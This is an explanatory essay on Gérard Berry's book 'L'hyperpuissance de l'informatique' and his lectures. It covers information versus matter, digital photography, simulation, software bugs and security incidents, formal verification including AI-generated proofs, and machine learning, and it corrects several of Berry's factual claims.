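# Gérard Berry's book "L'hyperpuissance de l'informatique" (2017) and its account of computing

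## The book, its author and its argument about algorithms

*L'hyperpuissance de l'informatique* is a book for general readers by the French computer scientist Gérard Berry. The Paris publisher Odile Jacob published it in October 2017, and an English edition, *The Hyperpower of Informatics*, followed in 2021. Berry uses "informatics" (*informatique* in French) to mean the science and technology of processing information with algorithms, programs and machines. His central claim is that people misunderstand computing because they approach it with habits of thought formed on physical things. Berry (2021) develops this claim over some 600 pages, with case studies of telephones, the internet, cameras, maps, medicine and the sciences, followed by chapters on programming errors, security and the future of the field.

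### Berry and the origin of the book

Berry started research in 1970 at the École des mines, a Paris engineering school, and from 1983 worked on programming languages for machines that must respond at once to their surroundings, such as aircraft flight controls. His own language, Esterel, belongs to a family of languages that deliberately simplify timing. As Berry explains in *Pourquoi et comment le monde devient numérique*, the published summary of his 2007–2008 lectures, the programmer assumes that all parts of a system follow one logical clock and exchange signals in zero time. This makes it much easier to guarantee that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, as a driver expects of a brake pedal.

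Berry (2022) recalls in *Algorithmes, machines et langages* that from 2001 to 2009 he was scientific director of Esterel Technologies, which turned Esterel and related languages into industrial products. One of its tools, SCADE, generated several million lines of code for the Airbus A380, including flight control and braking code. The Collège de France, a public institution in Paris whose lectures are open to everyone, appointed him to one-year chairs in 2007–2008 and 2009–2010. He then held a full chair there, *Algorithmes, machines et langages*, from 2012 to 2019. In 2014 he received the gold medal of the CNRS, the French national research organisation.

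In the preface to *The Hyperpower of Informatics*, Berry (2021) traces most of the book's content to his Collège de France lectures. Many of the ideas, and his ways of talking about them, came from lessons he gave at a Montessori school in Mouans-Sartoux, on the French Riviera, first to children aged nine to twelve and then to those aged six to nine. He wrote the book during a sabbatical year in 2016–2017 and drew on it for his last course, *Où va l'informatique ?* ("Where is informatics going?"), in 2018–2019.

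Berry writes in the introduction that in 2008 most of the politicians, industrialists, doctors and lawyers he met seemed constantly surprised by developments that researchers and companies had planned and announced in advance. Ten years later he found them still surprised, and now also afraid. He attributes this to a literature that describes the effects of digital technology but not its causes. In the book he tries to explain those causes, mostly through examples, and he says he will have succeeded only if the reader builds "a new mental model" instead of fitting computing into patterns inherited from earlier centuries.

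### From matter to information

That model has four components. Data are information encoded as numbers so that a machine can store and process it. An algorithm is a systematic method of calculation, independent of any machine or programming language. A program is an algorithm written in full detail in a language that a computer can execute. The machine is the physical object that performs the calculations, turning the program into actions.

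Data and information are not quite the same thing. "20 degrees" is a piece of data, and Berry pointed out in an April 2019 talk that it means pleasant weather in Europe and frost in the United States, where people use Fahrenheit. An example from his 2007–2008 course shows the difference between an algorithm and a program. The algorithm sorts a list by cutting it into two halves, sorting each half by the same method, then merging the halves by repeatedly comparing their first items and taking the smaller. A person could follow these steps with a pack of cards, but a program must also specify details such as where the list sits in memory and what to do when one half runs empty. The running time, however, depends mainly on the algorithm, and for n items it grows in proportion to n log n. For a thousand items (an illustrative number, not Berry's), that means roughly 10,000 steps, against almost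 500,000 for a method that compares every pair.

Berry's argument begins by contrasting information with matter, energy and waves. In *Où va l'informatique*, his April talk to the École de Paris du management, Berry (2019) said that the science and industry of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries rested on a triangle of these three. People find the triangle largely intuitive, and schools still build their teaching on it. In *La photographie numérique, un parfait exemple de la puissance de l'informatique*, a lecture on digital photography, Berry (2018) said that information weighs nothing, does not burn, and can be stored, copied and transmitted perfectly.

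Berry's earlier course explains in what sense digital copying is perfect. Every physical line has some noise, so some of the transmitted digits arrive wrong. Engineers therefore add redundant digits, calculated from the message, that allow the receiver to reconstruct the original. Perfect copying thus depends on mathematics to correct physical errors, and the noise in the line limits how much information can be sent this way. The American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out that limit for a given level of noise.

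Information also does not depend on its medium. Text once meant ink on paper, recorded sound meant grooves in vinyl, photographs meant chemistry, and engineers managed forces with springs and gears. Each was a separate trade with its own training. In the talk *Les inversions mentales de l'informatique* (Berry and Deshayes, 2011), Berry described how all four became one trade once everything took the form of numbers. General algorithms store, copy, compress and encrypt the numbers whatever they represent, and specialised ones then search a text or sharpen a picture.

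The British mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single kind of machine, the universal machine, can carry out any computation, given the right program. Berry concludes that a supercomputer and the controller of a washing machine do not differ in nature, only in price and speed. Memory belongs on that list too, since Turing's idealised machine has an unlimited amount and a washing machine has little. Even so, a better chip or a better algorithm helps both astronomers and makers of video games, and a method that works in one field can move to another with little change. This argument is the best part of Berry's explanation of why computing spread so far.

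Berry's explanation of why informatics spread so fast is weaker. He argues that it is a science of construction, whose practitioners do not have to study nature first because they build their own objects. A new drug, he says, may take ten years of work on molecules and five more to reach patients, whereas the inventors of AltaVista, an early web search engine, got it working in two and a half months. But in the 2019 talk he also said that a smartphone's software has a few hundred million lines, which thousands of people took a very long time to write. A first working version can be built very quickly, but developing it into a large and reliable system often takes a long time.

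### Mental inversions

Berry calls the effect of all this on ordinary thinking "mental inversion". In Le Figaro (2012), he defined the term as a reversal in how people perceive elementary actions of daily life. He put the idea more precisely in *Où va l'informatique* (2019), the outline of a January lecture in his last course, where he wrote that computing leads people to do familiar things differently, or even backwards, by putting information before matter.

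In the 1970s, a telephone caller dialled a place. If a friend answered, the caller knew where he was, and if he didn't, the caller could infer that he was not at home. A mobile call reaches a person wherever that person happens to be, so the first question is now "Where are you?"

Maps changed in the same way. In 1999 Berry would buy a map, find his location and his destination on it, and work out a route. By 2012 his phone held all the maps and first showed him where he was. He then typed in his destination and the route appeared.

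Perfect copying also inverts ideas about property. A child who gives a friend a music file still has the file. A legislator who grew up with compact discs thinks of theft as a loss, because taking a disc leaves its owner without it. Berry used this example in 2011 to explain why children found it so hard to accept Hadopi, the French law against unauthorised file sharing.

These examples show well that habits have changed, but they show less about why. The mobile call needs radio masts and the map needs satellites, and both depend on waves, one corner of the old triangle. In the 2019 outline, Berry himself credits the physics of semiconductors and optical transmission with supplying the computing power. Still, a reader could accept every one of these stories and attribute the change to better radios. The camera is much stronger evidence of calculation taking over work that a physical object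 used to do.

### Digital photography

Pressing the shutter of a digital camera starts a long series of calculations, whereas with film it more or less settles the picture. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, each behind a coloured filter, so each cell measures only one colour. A first algorithm estimates the missing colours at every point from the neighbouring cells. Others adjust brightness, contrast and colour balance, sharpen the image and reduce noise. In his 2018 lecture, Berry goes through these steps one by one, including the correction of distortions caused by the lens.

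A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, so that the wall of a building near the border of the picture bows outward. The bending follows a law: how far a point shifts depends on its distance from the centre of the image. Engineers can measure that law for a given lens and store it as a formula. A program then moves every point to where an ideal lens would have put it. Here is a simple formula of this kind, as an illustration that is not Berry's:

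corrected radius = r(1 + kr²)

In this formula, r is the distance of the recorded point from the centre of the image, and k is a number that describes the lens. If r = 0.8 and k = 0.1, then kr² is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, and the point moves from 0.8 to 0.8 × 1.064, or about 0.851. A point at 0.4 moves only to about 0.406. The ends of a bowed line are farther from the centre than its middle, so the program pushes them outward more, and with the right k the line comes out straight.

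Correcting images with algorithms changes what counts as a good lens. Opticians spent more than a century reducing distortion by adding and refining pieces of glass. The remaining distortion is small but complicated, which makes it hard for an algorithm to remove. A simple, cheap lens distorts more, but in a regular way that a formula can undo. Frédéric Guichard of the French imaging company DxO Labs made this point at a seminar in Berry's 2007–2008 course, and Berry concluded that manufacturers should design lens and algorithms together. In 2011 he described the modern camera as a set of algorithms with a lens in front.

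In *Où va l'informatique*, the slides of the January lecture, Berry (2019) distinguishes results that physical means could achieve alone from those that require computing. Correcting the perspective of a building is physically feasible, though not simple, and in the April talk he acknowledged that very expensive lenses keep wide-angle lines straight. In these cases, computing makes a known result cheap. A camera can also take six shots in quick succession, each focused at a different distance, and an algorithm can combine the sharp parts into one image that is sharp from front to back. Berry labels this impossible by physical processes alone. Phones depend heavily on such merging because their sensors are small; the iPhone 7's has about a fiftieth of the area of a 35 mm film frame.

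Calculation can only use what the sensor recorded, though. Berry notes that digital sensors saturate abruptly, and where they do, the detail in a bright sky is missing from the data. He also advises photographers to keep the raw file, because they cannot properly correct the colour balance once the camera has produced an ordinary compressed image.

The same division of labour holds in medicine. An MRI scanner produces a huge number of noisy measurements, from which algorithms compute the image, though patients assume it takes a picture of them the way a film camera does. Berry put the cost of those algorithms at half the cost of the machine.

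### Simulation

Algorithms correct a physical process in photography and replace one in simulation. Berry's January 2019 slides describe three substitutions: information replaces matter and energy, algorithms replace the laws of nature, and computing time replaces physical time.

The third substitution is the least obvious. A simulation program starts with a description of a system at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of many stars. It applies the laws of motion to calculate the description a short step later, then repeats the calculation from there. The length of a simulated step is independent of the time the computer takes to calculate it. Two galaxies merge far too slowly for anyone to watch, but astronomers can simulate the merger quickly and check the result against real galaxies observed at different places in the sky. Proteins fold in microseconds, too fast to follow, but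 biologists can slow the process down in a simulation. If each step covers a millionth of a billionth of a second (a typical value, though not one that Berry gives), a single microsecond takes a billion steps, and the researcher can stop at any of them. Flight simulators for training pilots must run simulated time at the same speed as real time.

Berry warns on the same slide that nobody finds oil by drilling into the map. A simulation contains the laws and starting data that people put into it. If either is wrong, a faster computer won't correct the result, which is why the comparison with real galaxies matters.

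### Where matter and mathematics still set limits

In the introduction, Berry calls it essential that the physical nature of the objects that store data and perform calculations is irrelevant. He is more careful in the lectures, where his simulation slide concedes that computing needs matter and energy, but says that these are the same for every task and unrelated to those of the phenomenon under study. This defends the thesis well as a claim about method but does little to support it as a claim about the resources computing uses, and much of the evidence against that second claim comes from Berry himself.

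Chips improved for decades at the pace of Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a given area doubles every two years. Berry stresses that this pace was a concerted decision by industry and not a law of physics. His figures fit it well. The first microprocessor, around 1970, had 2,400 transistors, and chips reached nearly 30 billion in 2019, which is between 23 and 24 doublings in 49 years. But the clock speed of processors had stopped rising by 2019, because faster switching and leaking current produce too much heat.

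In the summary of his 2007–2008 course, Berry predicted that energy and economics would slow the chip industry before the physics of miniaturisation did. He remarked that one of the lightest products comes from one of the heaviest industries. In the April 2019 talk, he said that Samsung's plant for 5-nanometre chips had cost about $12 billion, and that each plant for the next generation, 3 nanometres, would cost $20 billion to $30 billion. He expected only two or three places in the world to have one. He said that GlobalFoundries, one of the largest manufacturers, had failed to reach 7 nanometres for lack of money rather than for technical reasons.

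Electricity has since become a constraint on a scale that Berry's lectures barely touch. His January 2019 slides mention data farms that draw 20 megawatts each. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) puts the consumption of the world's data centres at about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, equivalent to some 2,800 such farms running day and night. The physical machine still doesn't change what a calculation means, since a program gives the same result on any machine, but it strongly affects who can afford the calculation.

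Some limits on computing are mathematical, so better hardware cannot remove them. Berry's 2007–2008 course includes Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a program A could do this, we could use it to build a program M that takes the text of any program and runs A to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. M loops forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no. When M is given its own text, it therefore stops if A has predicted that it would not, and loops if A has predicted that it would stop. A is wrong either way, so A cannot exist. The proof works because a program can take another program as data, which is also what allows the universal machine to run any program.

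Other problems can be solved in principle but can take far too long. One of them, SAT, is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all (this illustration is also not Berry's). Every method Berry knew of in 2008 took exponential time in the worst case. But in the summary of his last year of teaching, he reported that modern algorithms solve many SAT problems of great practical importance very efficiently, and that nobody really knows why.

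Similarly, Turing's result rules out any single method that works for all programs, but a proof about a particular program may be quite easy. For example, the sorting algorithm described earlier must stop because it always calls itself on a shorter list.

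## Bugs and security holes

Most programs are far longer than a sorting routine, and very few have been proved correct. Berry's book has chapters on programming errors and on security, and he also explained both subjects in talks and lectures between 1996 and 2023.

### The obedient machine

Berry considers a bug to be a human error. In *Le logiciel, sa construction et ses bugs*, a talk to the French Academy of Technologies, Berry (2023) argued that software never makes a mistake, because circuits do exactly what the program specifies. The mistake is usually made by the people who designed the program or those who wrote the tools that translate it into machine code. Chips sometimes contain design errors too, but people also design the chips. Programs that derive their behaviour from data fit this definition less well, since nobody wrote that behaviour by hand.

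Berry (1996), in *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?*, asked an audience of managers to imagine writing down how a whole company works for staff who are completely stupid and completely obedient. Real employees tend to notice an absurd order, whereas a computer carries it out. Mechanical parts also have tolerances, so one that is slightly too large may still work, but adding two characters to a program can change everything it does.

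His main example was Ariane 5, the European rocket that exploded on its first flight in June 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. One routine was useful only before lift-off, and Ariane 5 did not need it at all, but it kept running during the flight. It stored the rocket's horizontal speed as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large, and the guidance unit reported a failure and stopped. The backup unit ran the same program and did the same within milliseconds, so the rocket was lost although both units were physically intact.

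Switching to a backup makes sense for mechanical parts because two of them rarely wear out at the same time. Identical programs, however, contain the same errors, and Berry said that a hundred rockets would all have exploded at the same point. Ariane is probably his best evidence that habits learned from physical things mislead people about computing, because competent engineers applied a sensible rule for mechanical parts to software.

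### From a stray letter to an attack

In the 2023 talk, Berry described a finance company whose management program started properly every morning except on Wednesdays. At start-up, the system wrote the name of the day into memory, where the programmers had reserved eight characters for it. The next position held the user's reply, where a "y" meant that the program should start in maintenance mode. "Wednesday" is the only day name with more than eight letters, and its ninth letter, "y", landed in that position, so the program started in maintenance mode.

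Programmers call this memory corruption. Suppose the program had stored a name typed by a visitor instead of the day (this variation is not Berry's). Anyone could then have entered maintenance mode by typing a nine-letter name ending in "y". Many real attacks use the same principle. If surplus data overwrites the address of the next instruction, an attacker who chooses the data carefully can make the computer run his own code. In his lecture *Les questions scientifiques de la sécurité informatique*, Berry (2019) showed Apple's notes on an update to macOS, the operating system of its computers. One error it fixed had allowed a doctored font file to run arbitrary code when the computer processed it.

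Ordinary tests tend to miss such errors because the program works correctly on every input of the expected length. Berry attributes most security holes to these errors and says that programmers leave out the memory checks to make programs faster. He estimated in 2023 that people find between 5 and 30 bugs of this kind in each new version of macOS, Windows and even Linux.

Berry distinguishes safety, a system's correct behaviour in all circumstances, from security, its resistance to deliberate attack. The computer scientist Gilles Dowek illustrated the difference in *Audition publique, ouverte à la presse, sur le risque numérique* (2013), a hearing held by the Office parlementaire, which advises the French parliament on science and technology. An aircraft crash caused by engine failure is a safety problem, while one caused by a bomb is a security problem.

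A system can be insecure even if its program has no bugs, for example when people choose weak passwords. In *Compléments et réponses aux questions*, Berry (2019) recommends random passwords of about twelve characters, kept in a password manager so that the user has to remember only the one that opens it.

Other attacks exploit the physical machine. Meltdown, which researchers made public in 2018, relies on fast processors working ahead. The processor may read data before checking that the program is allowed to see them. It then discards the result, but a trace remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times a series of memory accesses and works out the secret from the one that is unusually quick. The attack can work even if the attacked program is correct. This poses a problem for the claim in the book's introduction that the physical nature of the machine is irrelevant, because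 the attacker learns the secret from a physical property, time.

### Toyota, Jeep and WannaCry

Berry's best-known cases illustrate real dangers, but he gets several of the facts wrong. In 2023 he said that a failure of Toyota's engine-control software had killed 89 people and cost the company more than $2.5 billion in fines. His January 2019 slides quote Michael Barr, a software expert who testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma court in 2013. According to Berry, Barr concluded that memory corruption could stop a critical task on the car's computer, causing the driver to lose control of the throttle while many of the safeguards also failed. Barr called the safety architecture "a house of cards" and said that some functions were too complex to test reliably.

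Barr showed what the software could do, and it seems to have been poor, but nobody has shown that it caused 89 deaths. That number comes from complaints that the US road safety agency had received by 2010 about cars accelerating on their own. The agency asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics. In 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause this, though they added that this did not prove there was none. Some of the accidents had mechanical causes, such as floor mats that trapped the pedal. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay the US government a $1.2 billion penalty for misleading the public about mechanical defects of this kind. The Oklahoma jury did find Toyota liable for one fatal crash after hearing Barr's testimony.

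The flaw in the Jeep Cherokee was more purely a security problem, because drivers would not have encountered it in ordinary use. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into a Cherokee over the internet, through its entertainment system, while a journalist was driving it. They could disable the transmission and, at low speed, the brakes, but they could steer only when the car was in reverse. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Berry overstated the attack in April 2019 when he said that it gave total control of the car.

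WannaCry, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom, spread around the world in May 2017. In the same talk, Berry said that it had hit 83 hospitals in England and that all their computers ran Windows XP, a system Microsoft had long advised people to abandon. The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack had affected at least 81 of 236 NHS trusts (a trust may run several hospitals), some of which were disrupted without being infected. The office also reported that most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but lacked an update that had been available for two months. The main failure was therefore slow updating, which supports the advice in Berry's security lecture to install updates immediately but does not support his claim about XP.

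Berry also said that the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain had lost €200 million in this attack. Saint-Gobain's loss came from NotPetya, a separate attack that began on 27 June 2017. The company estimated that NotPetya cut its sales for the year by about €250 million and its operating profit by about €80 million. Berry's security lecture lists the two attacks separately, but it also includes a sketch, marked as more or less fictional, in which WannaCry costs an unnamed company €200 million. He may later have confused the two attacks.

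### How probable is a remaining bug?

The French nuclear safety institute, IRSN, asked Berry to assess the software that shuts down reactors in an emergency. As Berry told it in April 2019, members of its scientific council asked him for the probability that the program still contained a bug. He answered that the probability was one if the program contained a bug and zero if it didn't. They objected that every failure has a probability, and that it can't be zero or one. Berry then asked them for the probability that Pythagoras' theorem is true. They called the question idiotic, and he replied that it was the same as theirs, because a program is a mathematical theorem and a theorem never breaks down.

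A program does not wear out like a pump, whose failure rate engineers can measure. A bug that shows up in a program's tenth year has been there since someone wrote the faulty line. Copies of the same program also do not fail independently. Berry's slides mention Microsoft's Zune music players, which all ran down their batteries together on 31 December 2008, the last day of a leap year.

But the council's question can be given a number in at least two sensible ways. Dowek offered one at the 2013 hearing, where Berry had said that the question made little sense for software. In his example, a chip multiplies correctly except that 0 × 0 gives 256. The bug is certainly there, but the probability that it is triggered is the probability that a user multiplies 0 by 0. This works for safety, where the inputs come from ordinary use, but not for security. As Berry had already pointed out to the Office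 parlementaire, good hackers look for the faulty input, so the probability becomes one.

Probability can also measure uncertainty about a fixed fact. A coin lying under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but a person who has not looked can reasonably put the chance of heads at one half. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby applied this idea to software in a 2012 paper on safety systems with two channels, an arrangement used in reactor protection. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault at all. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect does not depend on the particular event that defeats the complex channel, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

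P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and experts put the chance that the simple one is imperfect at 1 in 100 (both numbers are illustrative), the system fails at most once in 100,000 emergencies. The 1 in 100 is hard to justify because it depends on judging how carefully people built and checked the program. Still, a regulator deciding whether to license a reactor needs an estimate of this kind, and "zero or one" doesn't provide it. The comparison with Pythagoras also assumes what the council wanted to know. People are certain of the theorem because they have a proof.

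### Testing and safer languages

Berry's first remedy is testing, and he quotes the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that tests can find bugs but cannot show that there are none. As another illustration, suppose a program gives a wrong result for one input in a million. A thousand random tests will miss the error 99.9% of the time. Even three million tests leave about a 5% chance of missing it, and an attacker who has studied the program may trigger it on the first attempt.

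Better programming languages prevent some errors, so nobody has to look for them. Much of the world's system software is written in C, which lets a program write past the end of a reserved space in memory. Berry recommends Rust, a newer language designed to be efficient without allowing this. A Rust program that tried to put a ninth letter into an eight-letter field would normally stop with an error. The finance company would still have had trouble that Wednesday, but nobody could have used the mistake to break in. Rust does little for the enormous amount of existing code, much of which Berry said is too hard to reread and therefore to correct.

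### Formal verification

Formal verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Engineers prove mathematically that the program meets it, usually with software that checks every step. For the finance company's program, the specification could be that it must never write outside the eight reserved positions (this example is not Berry's either). A corrected version uses a counter i, which starts at 1 and increases by 1 after each letter, and copies letter i into position i only while i is at most 8. Every write therefore goes to a position between 1 and 8, however long the word is. This argument covers every possible word, which no number of tests could do.

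On Wednesdays, however, the corrected program stores "wednesda". This meets its specification, which did not require it to keep the whole name. Berry similarly blamed the Boeing 737 Max crashes on the design of the whole system rather than on a software bug. If the specification was the problem, proving that the software met it would not have helped.

Some systems are much easier to specify than to program. Dowek told the Office parlementaire that air traffic control algorithms can be very complex, although their task of keeping a minimum distance between aircraft at all times is simple to state. He was asked to prove an existing algorithm correct but failed, so he proposed his own. He advised engineers to develop a program and its proof together.

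The Paris metro is Berry's favourite example of success. In April 2019 he said that the software of the automatic lines 1 and 14 had never needed testing, because engineers had verified it mathematically. For line 14 they used the B method, developed by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. They started from a short mathematical description of what the system must do and added detail step by step until they had a program, proving at each step that the new version agreed with the previous one. Berry's claim can apply only to the program, because a proof about code cannot show that the brakes grip or that a sensor reports the train's true position.

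An error in the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can also introduce a bug into a correct program. Xavier Leroy and his team at Inria, the French computing research institute, therefore built CompCert, a compiler for C, and used the proof software Coq (now called Rocq) to prove that the translation preserves a program's behaviour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Berry said in April 2019 that CompCert had been proved to contain no errors.

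Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random but valid C programs, translates each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

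In 2023 Berry said that Csmith had found hundreds of bugs in C compilers but none in CompCert. In fact, Yang's team did find errors in CompCert, but in parts the proof did not cover, such as the part that reads the C text and prepares it for translation. After these were fixed, about six years of processor time produced no further case of wrong code, which was true of no other compiler in the study. CompCert is therefore excellent evidence for formal verification, but Berry's claim holds only for the parts that Leroy's team proved correct.

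### Proofs at a larger scale

For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to proving programs correct. Dominique Bolignano, who had founded a company to sell verified software, told the Office parlementaire in 2013 that proving programs was expensive and that experts were scarce. He proposed proving only the part of a phone's software that its security depends on, which is tens of thousands of lines out of tens of millions. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

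AI has since greatly reduced that cost. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases corrected them before writing the proof. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or almost 1.5 million per library. By comparison, the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of 2005, has about 60,000 lines.

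Reading that much is impossible, but it is also unnecessary. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had explained ten months earlier, in *Prediction* (2025), that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He predicted that this would make verification cheap enough for general use.

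Anthropic reports proofs of properties narrower than full correctness. For example, the proofs show that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The "wednesday" bug is an error of this kind, and Berry blames such errors for most security holes. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct, whereas a proof about a C program would. But they apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for one type of processor, RISC-V. They do not cover longer inputs or any part of the library that the test program never runs, and they do not show that the library computes the right answer.

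## Artificial intelligence in Berry's account

Claude learned to write such proofs by training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Berry discussed programs trained this way in early 2019, in the lecture course based on the book and in his April talk, more than three years before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

### A refocusing on data

In the April talk, Berry said he preferred the phrase "refocusing on data" (*recentrage sur les données*) to "artificial intelligence". His January slides illustrate what he meant by comparing the components of informatics in 2007 and 2019. In 2007 the field centred on calculation, with databases alongside. By 2019 data had become massive, and the centre had shifted to programs that analyse them statistically or learn from them. The most successful of these programs use deep learning, which relies on neural networks, very large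 formulas whose numbers a computer adjusts to fit examples.

Berry's phrase at least identifies a technical change, whereas "artificial intelligence" is very hard to define. The mathematician Cédric Villani, who wrote a report on AI for the French president in 2018, recalls this problem in Regards' *L'IA rend fou* (July 2026). He settled for a "pseudo-definition" of AI as any electronic technique that automates a task people had thought reserved for humans. Whether a program counts as AI then depends on what people used to expect of machines. Still, Berry did not entirely avoid the term. The Collège de France lists two of his symposia on medical imaging, in May 2018 and April 2019, with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their titles.

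Berry also acknowledged the results of artificial intelligence. His slides list the recognition of objects and speech, translation between many languages and the detection of tumours. In them he also warns against imitations, citing identical twins who sent their DNA to five ancestry companies and received five quite different answers. Berry suspected the algorithms, but the data may be equally to blame, since each company compares its customers with its own reference samples.

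In his summary of the course, Berry complained that the main media take up one subject at a time. They had announced that 3D printers would revolutionise manufacturing, then stopped mentioning them, although the printers still exist. Now they had moved on to AI and attributed to it miracles and dangers that, he thought, had little to do with reality. He exempted public radio from this criticism.

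### How a program learns

The lens correction described earlier can also show how learning works, though Berry does not use it this way. The formula moves a point from distance r to r(1 + kr²). In a hand-written program, an engineer measures the lens and types in k = 0.1, whereas a learning program works out k from examples.

Suppose someone photographs a grid whose true shape is known. One of its points appears at r = 0.8 and belongs at 0.8512. The program starts with an arbitrary value, say k = 0, and therefore leaves the point at 0.8, which is 0.0512 too small. It then calculates how much the result depends on k. Here, a small increase in k raises the result by r³ = 0.512 times as much. The program changes k in the direction that reduces the error:

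new k = old k + error × r³

The first step brings k to 0.0512 × 0.512, or about 0.026. The second brings it to about 0.046 and the tenth to about 0.095, and further steps bring it as close to 0.1 as needed. Programmers still chose the examples and wrote the form of the formula, the measure of error and the rule for changing k, but they did not write the value 0.1 themselves.

Neural networks apply this principle to millions or billions of numbers at once. In the lens formula, k measures how strongly the lens bends straight lines. A single number in a large network usually has no such clear meaning, because its effect depends on all the others. François Fleuret, who directs a machine learning group at the University of Geneva, writes in *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux* (2024) that modern AI "programs itself" and is difficult to analyse and interpret.

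Berry's January slides follow Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks, in classifying types of learning by where the correction comes from. In supervised learning, people provide the right answer for every example, as they did for the grid. In reinforcement learning, a program that plays go gets a result only at the end of each game, so it needs an enormous amount of practice. In self-supervised learning, the data contain the answer. For example, a program can cover part of an image, predict the hidden part and compare its prediction with the original. Berry suggested, with a question mark, that people also learn this way, as when a baby discovers gravity by watching things fall.

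Language models learn mainly through self-supervision, by predicting the next word of a text and checking the prediction against the actual word. The results surprised even specialists. In Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023), Fleuret says ChatGPT has abilities that go far beyond anything people taught it.

### Does the machine do only what it is told?

Abilities that nobody taught software are hard to reconcile with Berry's statement in April 2019 that it does only what people have told it to do. In the same talk, he gave an example that shows the difficulty, saying that learning algorithms could already detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from a phone photograph better than a doctor. This claim was too strong. The best-known study of the time, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), by Andre Esteva and colleagues, found a network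 about as accurate as 21 dermatologists and presented its use on phones as a future possibility.

Some of the same researchers later noticed a flaw, which Akhila Narla and colleagues described in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018). The network was more likely to classify a spot as malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors tend to place a ruler beside a spot that worries them, so rulers and cancer often appeared together in the training photographs.

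A programmer could have read every line of the program without finding any mention of rulers, because the rule was spread over millions of numbers.

Berry could reply that the machine followed its instructions exactly. People had told it to reduce its errors on a set of photographs, and relying on rulers did reduce them. The mistake was in the choice of photographs, so the remedy is to change them and train again. This reply is good on the question of responsibility, since it prevents a company from blaming its algorithm. It also fits Berry's January warning that a correlation is not an explanation and that learning from data can reinforce biases. Hand-written programs can be unpredictable too, since Turing proved that no general method can predict even whether any given program will stop.

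Engineers can often specify precisely what a hand-written program should do, but nobody can specify precisely what a malignant spot looks like, which is why researchers turned to learning. Without such a specification, nobody can prove the network correct, so people have to run it and observe what it does. Berry's formula still describes how a learned program executes each instruction, but it explains very little of the program's behaviour.

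Laurent Simon, a computer scientist in Bordeaux, draws a more radical conclusion in LaBRI's *Does AI Still Belong to Digital Science ?* (2025). He argues that the old methods for digital systems no longer suit AI. In his view, even the boundary between symbols and their meaning has become fragile, because language models calculate with points in huge spaces, and those points carry meaning. This poses a difficulty for Berry's distinction between data and information, in which a number such as 20 gets its meaning from a context outside the machine. But Simon's claim about the old methods goes too far, because neural networks run on ordinary computers, and attackers can still exploit memory errors in the surrounding code.

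### Practice before theory

Berry said in April 2019 that scientists had only a very vague idea of why and how deep learning works. This did not seem to trouble him much. Two months earlier, a listener with experience in computer vision had raised this concern in a written question to him. The listener wrote that neural networks mix knowledge about the world with procedures for processing it, and that such mixtures had always made it hard to explain why a system worked, let alone prove anything about it. He suggested the name "data-oriented programming", which Berry thought appropriate.

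In his February slides, Berry answered that engineers often get things to work first and explain them later. Mechanical engines, circuit design, much of electrical engineering and classical programming developed this way. People have only quite recently known how to specify what it means for a program to solve a given problem. Berry asked why people should not carry on with a method that succeeds.

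He also compared deep learning with SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, because theory does not explain the success of modern SAT programs either. The comparison is fair about theory but misleading about trust. When a SAT program finds a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula, whereas checking a diagnosis made by deep learning may require a biopsy.

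In his January slides, Berry raises the question of trust in connection with medicine. He asks whether people can rely on an algorithm that cannot explain its decisions, and whether doctors can always explain theirs. Often they can't, but colleagues can question a doctor, and a court can hold one responsible. Berry also asks who would answer for an algorithm's wrong diagnosis, but leaves the question open. Elsewhere in the slides, he wonders whether the next step would be to combine learning with models based on known laws, which provide better explanations.

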